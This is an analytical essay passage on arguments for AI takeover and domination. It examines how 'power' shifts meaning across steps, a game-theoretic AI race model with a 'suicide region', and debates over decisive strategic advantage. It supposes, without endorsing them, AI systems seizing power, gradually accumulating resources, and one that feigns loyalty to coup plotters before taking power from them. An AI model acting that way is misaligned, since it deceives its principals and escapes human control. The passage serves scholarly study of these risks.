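Including will in the definition of power makes sense for threats, because a threat that nobody believes gives no power. It makes less sense for brute force, because a government that could disarm all its rivals tomorrow still has that ability if it has scruples about using it, and its successor might have none. Bostrom distinguishes having an advantage from using it, and argues separately that an AI would use it. As Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* explains, he thinks that many of the things that hold humans back would not apply to an AI, such as most people's unwillingness to bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it.

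### The argument step by step

The works in the table differ, but most of them use some version of this argument:

1. An AI becomes far more intelligent than humans. This is power to, at least for intellectual tasks.
2. The AI, or whoever controls it, gains far more money, hardware and weapons than anyone else. These are power resources.
3. It defeats everyone who resists. This is power over others in open conflict, mostly through hard power.
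4. It controls outcomes in general. This is power with unlimited scope over the whole world.
5. Its control lasts. This is domination supported by structural power, because people can no longer change the arrangements they live under.

The word "power" fits every step of the argument, but its meaning changes between steps, so the argument looks more continuous than it is. Bales found one such change, between the power to act and domination. These changes do not make the conclusion false, but each one requires an extra premise.

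| Step | Premise that would justify it | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence to resources | A lack of intelligence is the main obstacle to getting resources, and their owners cannot keep them from the AI | Governments can confiscate wealth or cut off electricity |
| Resources to victory | The resources suit the conflict, and opponents cannot deter, copy or combine against the leader in time | Conversion may be slow, and some weapons may survive a first strike |
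| Victory to control of outcomes | The winner's aims do not require willing cooperation, or machines can replace it | Armies that win wars often fail to govern |
| Control to lasting rule | Nobody can catch up, revolt or take over from within | Rulers die, allies quarrel, and AI systems may change their aims |

Defenders of the argument have focused mostly on the first two premises. Forethought offers the best support for the other two, arguing that loyal AI systems could do the work for which rulers have always needed other people, and that rulers would no longer need to share power with generals and ministers. But this assumes that AI can run a whole economy and administration, not just win a war. Amadori and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a state that won an AI race could keep itself stable.

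Some versions of the argument skip steps, so an objection to one version may not apply to another. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* distinguishes an AI that destroys humanity rapidly from AI systems that gradually gain control of the future by accumulating power and resources. Rapid destruction ends the argument at step 3, so the difficulty of governing people is irrelevant to it. The gradual route can go from step 2 to step 4 without a conflict, as in gradual disempowerment, so nuclear deterrence does little to prevent it.

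### A race model that assumes the result

Formal models of an AI race often include domination among their assumptions. In one example, Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that can each deploy a very advanced AI. The AI is worth *V* if it works as intended, which has probability π. If it does not, both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Deployment costs the leader *I*, and the follower gets a share *S* of the benefits. The expected payoffs are

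Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π),

provided that *S* is below one half. For deployment to be worthwhile in itself, the leader's payoff must be above zero, which requires

*V* > (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π).

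If *V* lies between the two thresholds, each state would rather deploy than let the other do so, even though the leader expects to lose by deploying. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". A larger catastrophe widens the region instead of discouraging the race.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and π is 0.8.

| Follower's share, *S* | Leading beats following if *V* is above | Deployment is worthwhile if *V* is above |
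|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 |

If *V* is 30 and the follower gets nothing, leading is worth −6 and following −20, so both states race. If the follower gets 40%, leading is worth −15.6 and following −10.4, so each state would rather follow, and the suicide region no longer exists at that share.

Much therefore depends on *S*, which Tan assumes is close to zero. Tan argues, citing Bostrom, that the winner would dominate the loser militarily, politically and economically. The model shows what states would do if winning brought such domination, so its results cannot be evidence that winning would bring it. *S* also combines everything the loser might keep into one number. A country could lose nearly all its share of the AI market and still have its territory, government and enough nuclear submarines to deter an attack.

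This also affects Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence. In Tan's model of a nuclear standoff, a state that waits survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan argues that an AI race has no such restraint because the loser could not retaliate. But whether the loser could retaliate is one of the main disputes between the dominance doctrine's supporters and its critics.

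Tan has some good replies. States may race if they believe the loser will get nothing, whether or not that is true. If being dominated is worse than the present situation, the follower's payoff should be below zero even when the AI works, which would increase the pressure to race. Tan also treats *S* as something policy can change, and proposes agreements to share the benefits to close the suicide region.

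The cancellation also depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy at the same level of risk. Tan cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon's 2025 model of the period before a race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first.

### Would enough superiority bring every kind of power?

The best defence of the dominance arguments is that these distinctions stop mattering once an advantage is large enough. An AI that could invent any weapon, outwit any government and persuade almost anyone would be powerful whether power means having resources or achieving outcomes. It could use hard power if soft power failed, and build machines to do the work if people refused.

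This seems right in the extreme case. An agent that can bring about any outcome it likes can also bring about other people's obedience. Almost the only things it could not get by force are those that have to be freely given, such as genuine consent, and it might not want them. Bostrom's six superpowers come close to describing such an agent. But this defence shows only that domination would follow from overwhelming superiority, not how much superiority is enough. A smaller advantage gives much less reason to expect domination.

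**A small lead over capable rivals.** *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that a very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals with today's AI, but not over rivals whose AI is only slightly behind. Rivals could also steal the leading model, since current security cannot keep determined states out. Pimpale adds that current kinds of AI would probably take months or years to become strongly superintelligent, so several projects might be improving rapidly at once. An AI that went from human level to superintelligence within hours would leave its rivals much further behind.

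In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argued that even a fairly slow transition could produce a decisive lead. He reasoned that a great power 30 years ahead of the others during the industrial era could have taken over the world. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be between three years and about four months. Kokotajlo later added that the argument contained "a big mistake". Even without that admission, the conversion would work only if everything that mattered sped up equally, including building factories and training armies.

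**Superiority in one field.** Commenters on *Superintelligence 8* discussed an AI that traded shares so well that it gained a large part of the world's wealth. One thought this could give its owners dangerous power. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets before they let a single trader dominate them. The trader's wealth consists of claims that other people agree to honour, so it is a poor basis for power over the people who could cancel those claims. The outcome might differ if the AI spent its money on weapons or factories before anyone noticed.

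A commenter on Grace's post argued that a takeover might not require most of the economy, since control of the most important armed forces could be enough. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that economic superiority might not bring even that military control. A team with a budget of $1 billion that became 1,000 times more productive would still be smaller than the world's armed forces, and one that became 10,000 times more productive would have only a modest fraction of world output. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate such a team's assets than the team was to steal everyone else's.

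Christiano also described how a partial advantage could suddenly become an overwhelming one. If AI research ability became far more important than any other resource, a company might go from owning 0.01% of the world's resources to owning 90% without acquiring anything new, because what it already had would have become far more valuable. Christiano considered this fairly unlikely. He thought it would give a decisive advantage only if it happened fast and surprised most of the world, because with enough warning others would buy, build or seize the same resource.

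An AI's superiority, even if overwhelming, does not determine which humans, if any, hold its power. Aschenbrenner assumes that the state will hold it, while Forethought warns that a few people could take it from the state. Forethought also considers people who stage a coup with an AI that only pretends to share their aims. They might rule for a while before the AI took power from them.
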